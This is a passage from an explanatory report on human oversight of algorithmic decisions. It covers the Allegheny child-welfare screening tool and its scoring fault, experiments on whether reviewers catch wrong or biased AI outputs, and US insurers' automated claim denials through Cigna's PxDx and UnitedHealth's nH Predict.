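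Workers did less well with scores that were too high. They screened in for investigation 66% of all families with a mandatory message, and 57% of those who should not have had one. At lower scores, they treated overestimates much like correct scores. Workers gave less protection against false warnings, which can put a family under investigation, than against missed ones, which can leave a child in danger.

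The investigators' findings support the workers' judgement. Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low, and for 15% of the others. Kawakami and colleagues later found that investigators do not see the score. If that was already true in 2017, the wrong scores could not have influenced them directly.

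This evidence does not prove that workers noticed the errors. They could still read the history that the fault had turned into zeros, so a worker who judged a family from the records and the call would have produced much the same pattern without suspecting the score. The result for the family is the same either way, but the difference matters to an agency that wants to know whether its staff would report a broken tool. There is no sign here that the overrides alerted anyone to the fault.

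The comparison also treats a score as "correct" if the model would have produced it from the right inputs, but the model can be wrong about a child even then. Records also change as a case develops, for example when the suspected perpetrator turns out to be someone else. An investigation could add information that raises the recalculated score, which would make workers look more perceptive than they were. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought such changes probably mattered less than the fault, which seems plausible.

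### Why the workers could correct it

Because the researchers were studying past decisions, they could not vary one feature of the office at a time to see which mattered. They suggested that workers' access to the underlying records and their experience of screening calls without a score were both important. In July 2021, Kawakami and colleagues watched and interviewed nine call workers and four supervisors at the hotline, and their observations help explain much of why workers overrode wrong scores.

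The workers had information the model lacked. In one case, the score seemed high because the calculation included the child's father, but the call worker knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, the score was low, but the caller had described a worrying relative who was visiting, and the model had no record of the visit. Workers also recognised feuding parents who kept reporting each other, and each new report can raise the score even if the child is in no danger.

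Workers also interpreted facts that the model could only count. In a GroupLens blog post about the research, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a worker dismisses a ten-year-old prison record as irrelevant to the present. Participants in many laboratory studies have no such advantage, because the model is given everything they know and more. Kawakami and colleagues warn that these studies may underestimate how well people would do at work.

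Experience probably helped too, since many of the workers in 2016 and 2017 had learned to read the records before there was a score to consult. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a case study of child abuse hotline screening, reports that less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had made such decisions before the tool arrived. A close match isn't necessarily a mistake, but it gives less protection when the score is wrong. By 2021, four of the nine call workers in Allegheny County had never done the job without the tool. Bainbridge expected this loss of skill in automated plants.

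The workers also had the authority to override the scores. Without it, a worker who spotted the jailed father could not have acted on it, and would have been in the same position as Daniel with the button that does nothing. In De-Arteaga and colleagues' data, workers screened out about a third of the families with a mandatory message, although each one needed a supervisor's approval. Cheng and colleagues, who used corrected scores and a longer period, found that supervisors screened out 21% of the children with scores high enough for that message.

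It's harder to say whether an explanation on the screen would have helped. A list of inputs might have exposed the zeros straight away. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that workers might also have trusted the list, stopped opening the original records, and missed more errors.

### Guessing at the tool's logic

Most of the workers Kawakami and colleagues met knew very little about how the tool worked, even after using it for years. They tried to work it out themselves by placing informal bets on what a score would be. Some also ran the tool with and without one relative and compared the results.

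Workers often guessed correctly what affected the score. They thought that repeated reports and very young children raised it, which was true. They also thought that larger families scored higher. More parents and alleged perpetrators did raise the score, but more children lowered it. Some workers suspected that receiving public benefits still counted against a family, though the county had removed benefits records from the model in November 2018.

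These beliefs affected decisions because workers discount a high score when they think it comes from an irrelevant fact. If they guess wrong, they discount a warning that deserved attention. Workers could not explain some other scores. One supervisor saw a score drop from 14 to 7 although the inputs seemed unchanged, and experiences like this made workers distrust the tool.

Secrecy didn't fully prevent the behaviour the county feared, because workers still tried to steer the score by guessing what affected it. One worker, who believed that the type of allegation mattered, was reluctant to "go super crazy on allegations" when entering them if this might raise the score unfairly.

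Allegheny's workers found medium scores especially hard to use and generally disregarded them. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, reports the same habit from transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. Those caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores, but were unlikely to change a decision to match the score. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm relied too much on history and lacked context. Allegheny's workers made similar criticisms, often with good reason, but a worker who had misjudged a family could make them too.

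### Racial gaps with and without the workers

Cheng and colleagues compared the workers' actual decisions with a hypothetical policy of letting the score decide alone, under which the county would investigate every child with a score of 15 or more. They first found a gap of 20 percentage points between Black and white children under that policy, and 9 points under the workers' decisions. After the county supplied corrected data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*.

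| Share of children screened in, corrected data | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone, August 2016 to May 2018 | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers with the score, same period | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |

The workers' discretion kept the gap much smaller than it would have been under full automation, but the gap was almost the same size as before the tool existed. It is more accurate to say that workers prevented a larger gap than that they closed an old one. The county had never let the tool decide by itself, so the comparison is mainly useful for showing other agencies what might happen if they did.

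Most workers judged each call on its details and discounted scores that seemed to reflect a family's long history with public services. Because Black families tend to have more of that history, this narrowed the racial gap, though most workers did not set out to do so. In one case, a family with more than 50 uses of public behavioural health services scored 20. The worker wanted to screen the call out because the child was already in custody, so a home visit would achieve nothing. A few workers also consciously allowed for racial bias in who gets reported.

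A gap between groups of children does not by itself prove unfairness, since one group may face greater danger, and the researchers could not tell how much of the difference was warranted. A score can also correct workers' judgments. In a field experiment on child-protection screening, *Better Together?* (2025) found that giving workers access to an algorithm's score reduced racial differences in investigations of children with low scores.

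### Objections and the county's replies

Several workers told Kawakami and colleagues that they felt pressure not to override the tool too often. An internal analytics team discussed overrides of the mandatory message at monthly meetings. Nobody had told the workers what rate was acceptable, but one supervisor believed "someone's watching". Some workers admitted to following the score against their own judgement. Workers also had to explain overrides in writing, and those who used the form to question a score said they mostly received explanations of why the score was right.

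The county says the tool supports professional judgement and does not replace it. The tool's designers introduced the written explanation to make people stop and think, and the agency needs some way to notice a worker who dismisses every warning. But a monthly count of overrides doesn't distinguish good ones from bad ones. Workers also said they now disagreed with the tool less than they once had, so the independence that De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2016 and 2017 may have weakened.

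Workers also objected to what the model predicts. They wanted to know whether a child was safe now, for instance whether there was food in the house, while the model estimated the likelihood of events such as a new report or removal over two years. But a new report may come from a spiteful ex-partner, and a child may enter foster care after a conflict with a parent that involves no abuse. Removal also depends partly on the agency because, as one worker pointed out, only the agency can remove children.

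The county chose a two-year horizon so that workers would consider long-term risk as well as the immediate allegation, which they already paid attention to. It dropped new reports as a target in 2018. Cheng and colleagues also cite research on the second version in which children with higher scores had higher rates of hospital treatment for injuries. This suggests that the score reflects more than the agency's own habits.

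The county has described what the tool predicts inconsistently. Allegheny County (2019) wrote that it predicts foster care placement. One county page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, refers to future involvement in child welfare, while another page of the same name, which lists the tool's evaluations, says that the score estimates the likelihood of "experiencing harm within two years". The tool's second version was trained to predict placement, so a supervisor who reads "harm" could easily take a score of 19 to mean more than it does.

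Accuracy is central to the county's defence of the tool. The county says on its website that an independent ethical review found the tool appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than earlier approaches. *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) describes an evaluation the county commissioned from Stanford University. According to Cheng and colleagues' summary of the evaluation, accuracy improved for children whom the county investigated and may have fallen slightly for those it screened out.

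The evidence is less clear on whether the score alone was more accurate than workers using it. In the original data, the score alone was right for 51.0% of children and workers using it for 46.5%. In the corrected data, the score was right for 48.4% and the workers for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that neither could be called more accurate. Even a clear advantage for the score would have been hard to interpret, because "right" here meant predicting removals and new reports, which was not what the workers were trying to do.

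The call worker and supervisor decide whether to investigate before a parent has any formal chance to respond, and the parent cannot correct a misleading record that raised the score. The county replies that it consulted the community before the launch and commissioned outside reviews. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) cites research in which families and workers saw considerable benefit in some proposed uses of such tools. Consultation can improve a tool's design, but it does not give parents a way to dispute their own family's score.

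### The tool in 2025 and 2026

In October 2026, the county's website still described the tool as part of its everyday screening and said the county had advised other agencies on similar models. A federal question about disability discrimination appears unresolved. *Allegheny County DHS Decisions & Policies Regarding Rights, Services and Protections*, a website that collects criticism of the county, lists Associated Press stories about Justice Department scrutiny and the possible flagging of parents with disabilities. *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), an advocacy newsletter, states that the inquiry has been open since 2022 without public findings.

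The same newsletter describes a $6 million federal programme for state, territorial and tribal agencies to test predictive models in child welfare, including during hotline calls. Applications closed in July 2026, and the government expected to make up to ten awards around the end of September. Other agencies could copy Allegheny's model within a year or two, but they would also need staff who can assess a call without it.

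## Experiments on whether reviewers catch wrong and unfair outputs

Allegheny's workers followed wrong scores less often than correct ones, but the county's records don't show how often they were right to disagree, because nobody knows for certain which families needed an investigation. Experimenters avoid this problem by using cases whose answers they already know, so they can count both the wrong outputs that people catch and the correct outputs that they wrongly override.

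### Hits and false alarms

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose studying oversight with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse tasks such as finding a tumour on a scan. The signal is an error in the system's output. When a reviewer overturns a wrong output, it counts as a hit, and overturning a correct one counts as a false alarm.

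Both rates depend on the reviewer's sensitivity (how well they can tell wrong outputs from correct ones) and their threshold (how much evidence of an error they need before they object). Daniel could catch more of the wrong red bars by releasing payments at the slightest doubt, but he would also release more payments that deserved an investigation. To catch more errors without raising more false alarms, he would need better information or more skill.

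Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer overturns 60% of the wrong decisions and 10% of the correct ones.

| | Overturned | Left alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 30 corrected | 20 missed | 50 |
| Correct outputs | 95 spoiled | 855 still correct | 950 |

The number of errors rises from 50 to 115 because the reviewer misses 20 of the original errors and overturns 95 correct decisions. Although she is six times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a correct one, she adds more errors than she removes because there are 19 times as many correct decisions as wrong ones.

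More generally, let W be the number of wrong outputs, C the number of correct outputs, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate. Review removes H × W errors and adds F × C. If all errors are equally serious, review helps only when H × W is greater than F × C, which is the same as H/F being greater than C/W. Here C/W is 950/50 = 19, and H/F is only 6. With a hit rate of 60%, the reviewer would have to spoil fewer than 30 of the 950 correct decisions for review to help. This is equivalent to the DocBot rule that more than half of her overrides must be correct, and only 30 of her 125 are.

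Objecting less readily would help this reviewer only a little. Signal detection theory usually assumes that the apparent evidence of an error follows a bell curve, with one curve for correct outputs and another, further to the right, for wrong ones. The distance between their centres, written d′, measures sensitivity. It equals z(H) − z(F), where H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve. Her d′ is 0.25 − (−1.28), or about 1.5. With that sensitivity, she corrects as many errors as she introduces only if she is so reluctant to object that she lets through about three quarters of the wrong outputs. At her best threshold, she overturns about ten decisions in 1,000, and the errors fall from 50 to 47.

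The same reviewer could be very useful if she saw only applications that a program had flagged, and 400 of 1,000 flags were wrong. C/W would then be 600/400 = 1.5. If her two rates stayed the same, she would correct 240 wrong flags and wrongly reverse 60 correct ones, reducing the errors from 400 to 220. An agency therefore needs to know how often the system is wrong in the cases that reach the reviewer, which may be very different from its overall error rate.

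Errors rarely do equal harm. In the first example, review would be worth having if each error the reviewer corrected did more than about 3.2 times as much harm as each one she created. A wrongly frozen housing payment might get a tenant evicted, while a wrongly released one costs the city money it may recover. A city that considers eviction the worse outcome could let caseworkers lift freezes on their own but ask them to get a second opinion before imposing one.

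### Advice that people could not weigh

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, tested how people use risk scores for defendants awaiting trial. The participants were people recruited online through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, not judges. They read a description of a person alongside a risk score shown as a percentage, then gave their own estimate, according to Barot (2024) in *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, a literature review for the French data protection authority.

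Participants who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the algorithm alone, and they could not judge their own performance or the algorithm's. They also responded to the score differently depending on the defendant's race, raising their risk estimates for Black defendants and lowering them for white defendants. A reviewer can therefore add unfairness to a score as well as remove it, although untrained people judging short profiles may add more than judges would.

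Professionals can have similar trouble. Barot describes a 2021 study in which clinicians chose treatments for fictitious psychiatric patients, with or without a recommendation from a machine-learning system. The two groups did about equally well, and both did worse than the system alone. When the recommendation was wrong by the standard of a panel of psychiatric experts, clinicians who saw it did worse than those who didn't.

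The broadest evidence comes from *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), which is usually considered small. Combinations tended to do better than either people or AI alone when people were the more accurate of the two working alone, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

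In-Mind cites this research to argue that human involvement tends to reduce the accuracy of AI-based decisions. That is a fair summary for tasks where the AI is more accurate than people. But the comparison uses a demanding standard, which corresponds to what Gaube and colleagues call synergy, and an agency often doesn't know in advance whether its staff or its system is more accurate on a particular kind of case. Average accuracy is also a poor measure of whether people caught the errors that would have done the most harm.

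*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examines in more detail what goes wrong, combining ten datasets with over 41,000 choices by 1,229 people. The tasks included recognising skin cancer, colon lesions, faked videos, invented hotel reviews and people likely to be arrested again. The AI was right in 77% of cases.

When people disagreed with the AI's advice, they kept their own answer 80% of the time if they were right and the advice was wrong, and 66% of the time if the reverse was true. They were therefore only 1.2 times as likely to reject wrong advice as correct advice. Correct advice was about 1.6 times as common as wrong advice among these disagreements, so the condition for useful review was not met. In every 100 cases, people would have corrected about 10 of the AI's errors and replaced about 14 of its correct answers with wrong ones. These are rough averages over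 very different tasks, and in some of them people with advice did better than the AI.

On the whole, people in these datasets trusted the AI too little, the opposite of what the term "automation bias" suggests. Reviewers who override every output they doubt add little if they doubt correct outputs nearly as often as wrong ones, however independent they may look.

*Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm* (2026) reports that even untrained reviewers significantly reduced the number of false matches, in which commercial software mistakes two different people for the same person. Stricter settings produced fewer false matches, but reviewers found the remaining ones harder to catch, probably because only close lookalikes still got through. Reviewers' success also varied between algorithms of comparable accuracy, so an agency that buys the most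 accurate product may get one whose mistakes its staff can't recognise.

Improving a system can thus make review harder in two ways. If the system in the worked example became 99% accurate, the ratio of hit rate to false-alarm rate would have to exceed 99 instead of 19. If the improvement removed the obvious errors, the reviewer's hit rate would also fall.

### Deference to machines and deference to anyone

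Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested whether people follow an algorithm more readily than a human expert who gives the same advice. They ran three experiments in the Netherlands, two with citizens (605 and 904 participants) and one with 1,345 civil servants. The algorithm did not have more influence than the human expert in any of the experiments, so they found no evidence of automation bias in this sense.

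The second experiment also tested for what Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence, following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about a group. Citizens did this whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert, but civil servants did not. The civil servants took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest had made them more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants also differ from other citizens in training and experience, and some may have been careful to look unprejudiced so soon after the scandal.

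These results ease the worry that reviewers defer more to machines than to people, but they don't show that reviewers catch errors. A caseworker who accepts bad advice as readily from a colleague as from a program would show no automation bias in this design, and Marta's payment would stay frozen either way. Barot describes a 2021 experiment in which doctors received advice labelled as coming from an AI or from a person, though people had written all of it. The more expert doctors rated the advice lower when it carried the AI label, yet bad advice made their diagnoses worse whichever label it had. Barot suggests that the advice may have influenced the doctors because they saw it before forming their own view.

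People can also become too suspicious of algorithms. In forecasting experiments from 2015 that Barot summarises, participants who had watched an algorithm make mistakes tended to switch to a human forecaster, even when the human made up to twice as many errors. Seeing a few failures can therefore make a reviewer more likely to reject a system's outputs without making the reviewer any better at recognising which ones are wrong.

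### Hiring and lending with a discriminatory recommendation

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, ran one of the largest experiments on whether oversight prevents discrimination (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). In the first stage, 528 people in Italy and Germany acted as job and loan applicants. They spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers and played a game in which they received money to invest and decided how much of the proceeds to return.

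The researchers then trained models to predict which applicants would do well. A "generic" model used each applicant's gender and nationality along with their age, education, income and interview score. A "fair" model left out gender and nationality. The generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

In the final stage, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each made twelve choices between pairs of applicants. 460 worked without AI, 474 had recommendations from a fair model and 477 had recommendations from a generic one. The researchers told participants that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate. The screen used plus and minus signs to show how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade, so participants could see when the system had lowered a woman's grade because she was a woman.

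Participants were nonetheless equally likely to follow the fair and the discriminatory recommendations. In a conference abstract on the experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues put the share at 55% in both cases. The overall rate at which people overrode a system's recommendations therefore did not indicate whether that system was discriminating.

Agreement of 55% is only slightly above the 50% expected from choosing between two applicants at random. In the Commission's own summary, EU Policy Lab (2024) accordingly wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". In a later summary, EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed instead that overseers followed both systems equally often, and that oversight may even perpetuate discrimination. The two descriptions are compatible, but they suggest different remedies. If people ignore the advice, a fairer model won't achieve much by itself.

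The fair model reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality. Engineers had removed nationality from the model, but participants could still see where each applicant came from and take it into account. When asked about their preferences, German and Italian participants tended to favour applicants from their own country.

Participants may have accepted discriminatory advice partly to earn more. The researchers paid them according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done, and the generic hiring model was about 91% accurate, compared with 85% for the fair one. Both figures may be too high, because the researchers had no separate test set. In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the model. Failure to meet Sterz and colleagues'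 condition of fitting intentions seems to have hindered oversight here at least as much as a lack of information.

In a more recent hiring experiment at the University of Washington, people's decisions also mirrored the AI's bias. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that the bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test designed to reveal unconscious associations. Such a test is easy to give, but most of the bias remained.

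Researchers have to define an unfair output before they can count how often reviewers catch one. Langer and colleagues stress that someone has to choose this definition. For example, a hiring recommendation could count as fair if it would be the same for a man and a woman with identical files, or fairness could require the system to recommend men and women at similar rates. The fair model in the Commission's experiment ignored gender but still used income, so it could meet the first definition and fail the second if the women earned less.

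A reviewer who applies one definition of fairness will overturn some outputs that are correct under another. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, ask whether an employer's reviewer would be bound by the fairness standard of the company that supplied the system. They add that the accepted answer can shift over time, which makes it hard to prove that automation bias distorted a reviewer's decision, since the reviewer may have used another standard.

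### A randomised trial in a courtroom

Few researchers have been able to randomise what real decision-makers see. *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial that did so in Dane County, Wisconsin, with a score called the Public Safety Assessment. In about 1,900 cases, the trial randomised whether the judge received the score before setting a defendant's release conditions. Providing the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on defendants' later behaviour.

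The assessment is a published points system based on age, the current charge and criminal history. It is interpretable, so we cannot infer from the trial how judges would react to an opaque model. The trial also measured the effect of giving judges a score, whereas oversight usually means making a judge or caseworker responsible for correcting one.

A later analysis of the same trial comes closer to answering that question. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, found that giving judges the score did not make their cash bail decisions more accurate, and that letting the score decide alone would have made them less accurate. Researchers can see whether defendants reoffend only if the court releases them, so the comparison relies on statistical assumptions about those it did not release. The result is still a useful counterexample to the laboratory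 studies in which people made a better algorithm's decisions worse. A judge can learn things in a hearing that a nine-line points card leaves out.

### What explanations add

Many designers hope that reviewers will catch more errors if the system explains its outputs. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* They asked people to judge whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, and to answer law school admission test questions. They chose AI systems about as accurate as the participants, so that each could make up for the other's mistakes.

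AI advice improved people's accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further. The explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was right. Reviewers who see explanations of this kind object less readily but are no better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, so they catch fewer errors even though they feel better informed.

Berger and colleagues provide a partial check on this finding. They analysed more than 50,000 choices by 1,423 people across 16 experimental conditions in which the AI's advice came with an explanation. They found no clear pattern across the datasets in whether explanations helped people tell correct advice from wrong advice. Dermatologists who received explanations with a skin cancer diagnosis were no more accurate than those who received the diagnosis alone. Half of the 16 conditions came from Bansal and colleagues'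 experiments, so the analysis is not an independent replication.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) reported more hopeful results in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argued that people weigh the effort of checking an output against what they stand to gain. In five experiments, a total of 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. How often they accepted wrong suggestions depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow and how much money they could earn. Explanations led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions when the maze was difficult and the explanation made mistakes easy to spot.

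This may explain some of the disappointing results. To check a program's explanation for rating a beer review positive, people have to read the review, and then they hardly need the explanation. Daniel, by contrast, can quickly confirm the item on his list that says Marta moved three times, but that doesn't show whether she made a false statement. With a line such as "declared income €1,450, tax record €1,900", he could check two documents that could settle the matter. A program that has learned only a statistical resemblance to old fraud cases may be unable to produce such a line.

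Sterz and colleagues report that training reviewers, or showing them how confident the system is, also seems to help in some studies and not in others.

### Deciding before seeing the output

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested ways to make people think about an AI's suggestions. The 199 participants chose ingredient swaps to lower the carbohydrates in a meal, with suggestions from a simulated AI. Some had to make their own choice before they saw the suggestion, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. People followed wrong suggestions less often with these designs than with ordinary explanations.

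Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, and people who enjoy demanding thought benefited more than others. Both findings could cause problems in a benefits office, where a tired caseworker might type any answer to make the suggestion appear. An agency would also have to check that people who accept fewer wrong outputs don't reject more correct ones.

Berger and colleagues propose that a person and the AI each assess the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. This was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled estimate of about 4.5 points. It also did better in 11 of the 16 conditions with explanations and worse in three. All three came from a task where people tried to recognise fake hotel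 reviews and were right only 51% of the time without help, so the tie-breaker was little better than a guess.

The improvement came from accepting more of the AI's correct answers, not from catching more of its mistakes. When the AI was right and the first person wrong, the second person sided with the AI in 71% of cases, while people who saw the advice switched to it in only 34%. But when the AI was wrong and the first person right, the second person rejected the AI's answer in just 47% of cases, compared with 80% for people who saw the advice. People and machines apparently find many of the same cases difficult. On these averages, in every 100 cases the second person would correct about six of the AI's errors and overturn about six of its correct answers, so overall accuracy would be about the same as the AI's alone.

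This arrangement suits an agency that wants the highest accuracy and must keep people involved. It is less suitable if the agency's main worry is that the system will wrongly accuse someone, because accuracy on the cases the AI got wrong was about 12 points lower than with ordinary advice. The agency could instead let either person's objection stop an adverse decision, but it would then miss more fraud.

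The arrangement also takes staff time. The second person was needed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. If Daniel clears 80 files a day, a colleague would have to reread 18 to 39 of them. Berger and colleagues suggest giving this job to the best people, and pairing weak performers with strong tie-breakers raised accuracy by 17 points over AI advice. But the researchers got these results by combining answers that people had given separately, so nobody knew they were breaking a tie. In an office, a senior caseworker who learns that a trainee has disagreed with the program may guess who said what, and side with the program.

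### From laboratory tasks to office work

In the hiring and lending study, Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately gave the models only the information the human deciders would see. This made the comparison clean, but like most of these experiments, the study left out the extra knowledge that helped Allegheny's workers. The results therefore probably understate what reviewers can do on the job.

Other differences suggest that officials may catch fewer errors than participants did. The AI was wrong in nearly a quarter of the cases that Berger and colleagues analysed, so participants had frequent errors to notice. An official who sees a wrong output once a week has less reason to keep looking. Most participants also had little to lose. Barot notes that people may hesitate to depart from an algorithm when doing so makes them responsible for the outcome, and that very short deadlines make people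 more likely to follow its suggestion. A caseworker may face both pressures every day.

Workload alone can change how people review AI outputs. In workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they could use what they had learned about the AI's weaknesses to look for wrongly awarded points, or concentrate on borderline grades. The workshops did not establish whether these approaches catch more errors, but they suggest that reviewers who must approve everything will want to check selectively. An office could help by deciding openly what reviewers should focus on.

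Experience with a system may also matter, though most experiments last only one session. In the psychiatric study that Barot describes, clinicians who were more familiar with machine-learning tools followed both right and wrong recommendations less often, so they were more sceptical but no better at telling the two apart.

Employers and agencies seldom let researchers study real decisions. Aylin Caliskan, the Washington experiment's senior author, told HRD that getting real hiring data is "almost impossible" because of privacy concerns. An agency could use its own files to measure how well its reviewers catch wrong or unfair outputs. It would have to pick outputs at random, including ones that nobody questioned, and investigate each thoroughly enough to establish the right answer.

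Measuring how often reviewers catch a system's errors would take a lot of work. If a system is wrong 5% of the time, a full investigation of 1,000 files will find about 50 errors. A reviewer who caught 30 of them would have a measured hit rate of 60%, but with so few errors the true rate could easily be between about 46% and 74%. The false-alarm rate, measured on the other 950 files, would be accurate to within about two percentage points. An office that handles a few hundred cases a year may never learn how many of the system's errors its reviewers catch, though it could learn fairly soon how many correct decisions they reject.

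## Health insurance denials in the United States: more cases than reviewers can read

Large American health insurers have plenty of cases to learn from, but their doctors would struggle to read every file before refusing to pay. Many states require a doctor employed by the insurer, usually called a medical director, to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

Cigna's PxDx is a matching rule that anyone with the list could follow. nH Predict is a proprietary tool that UnitedHealth has used to predict the care older patients will need after leaving hospital. Journalists have described how Cigna's doctors used PxDx, based on internal records and accounts from former employees. UnitedHealth's use of nH Predict is the subject of a lawsuit that no court has yet decided.

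### Signing denials in batches

In 2021, Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a blood test because of persistent bone pain. The test showed a vitamin D deficiency. In a letter signed by a medical director, Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, calling the test "not medically necessary".

In a 2023 investigation, the news outlets ProPublica and The Capitol Forum found from Cigna's internal records that the medical director who signed van Terheyden's letter had rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022.

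PxDx is short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Cigna's staff listed the illnesses for which the company accepts each test or treatment. If a claim pairs a test or treatment with an illness not listed for it, the software marks the claim for denial. Former employees told ProPublica that medical directors then signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one doctor said that signing fifty took about ten seconds. According to company documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

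Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created PxDx to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. It disputed that PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them, but declined to explain further. Cigna added that PxDx does not deny anyone care because the review takes place after treatment.

The insurer can use the same list to approve claims that match and reject those that don't. ProPublica could not determine how many claims the insurer approved this way, but even a large number would not show that anyone had read the 300,000 rejected claims.

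Unlike the scores in the Dutch and Allegheny cases, a PxDx denial is easy to explain, because it means the test is not on the list for that diagnosis. But that explanation is little help to a doctor who has about a second to consider it. More time would not have been enough in van Terheyden's case. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although the test was meant to find out whether he had a deficiency. An independent reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test.

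### What 300,000 reviews would take

300,000 denials take 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each, which is less than a third of the roughly 320 hours a full-time doctor works in two months. If each denial took ten minutes, the total would be 50,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for about 156 doctors. Ten minutes is an assumption, and a simple claim might need only three, but even that pace would require about 47 doctors.

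An insurer with this many cases can hire more doctors, deny fewer claims or let the review become a formality. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team developed PxDx, told ProPublica that reviewing every rejection manually would require many more medical directors and make medicine more expensive. Former executives said that an ordinary denial can cost a few hundred dollars to process, about as much as many of the tests on the list. Cigna had previously found it better to pay cheap claims than to deny them.

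Ten doctors spending ten minutes per file could have read 19,200 claims in two months, about 6% of the total. Cigna would then have had to pay the rest, including some for tests that patients did not need. Muney argued that PxDx only identified claims that Cigna had a right to refuse, and that everyone benefits when insurers stop paying for unnecessary care. This is a reasonable argument for having a list, but the list cannot reflect anything in the patient's file.

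Cigna's estimates for one test show why nominal review was attractive. In 2014, the company considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. Its staff estimated that this would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial, and Cigna added the test. If each denial had cost $200 to process, Cigna would have lost money, so on these figures the saving depended on nobody reading the files.

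An insurer could also reject claims automatically and tell patients so in a letter without a doctor's signature. Patients would then at least know that no doctor had looked at their case. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes, automatically block payment for wrongly coded claims, but they do not reject claims on medical grounds this way.

### A prediction of when patients will leave care

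UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, a private alternative to traditional Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. After a hospital stay, some members need daily nursing or therapy in a skilled nursing facility. In July 2019, a company called naviHealth began reviewing these stays for UnitedHealth's plans with the help of nH Predict. UnitedHealth bought naviHealth in 2020.

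UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) presents nH Predict as a tool for planning care. The tool estimates how long patients will stay, how much therapy they will need, how much function they may regain and how likely they are to return to hospital. It also shows where similar patients went afterwards. According to the plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), it compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients.

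Patients and their doctors cannot see how nH Predict turns these details into an estimate. The plaintiffs allege that staff refused even to give patients their own reports, calling them proprietary. UnitedHealth denies this and says the tool provides information to nursing facilities, patients and families as well as to the company's own staff. But a family told to expect a 17-day stay still could not work out which facts about the patient led to that number.

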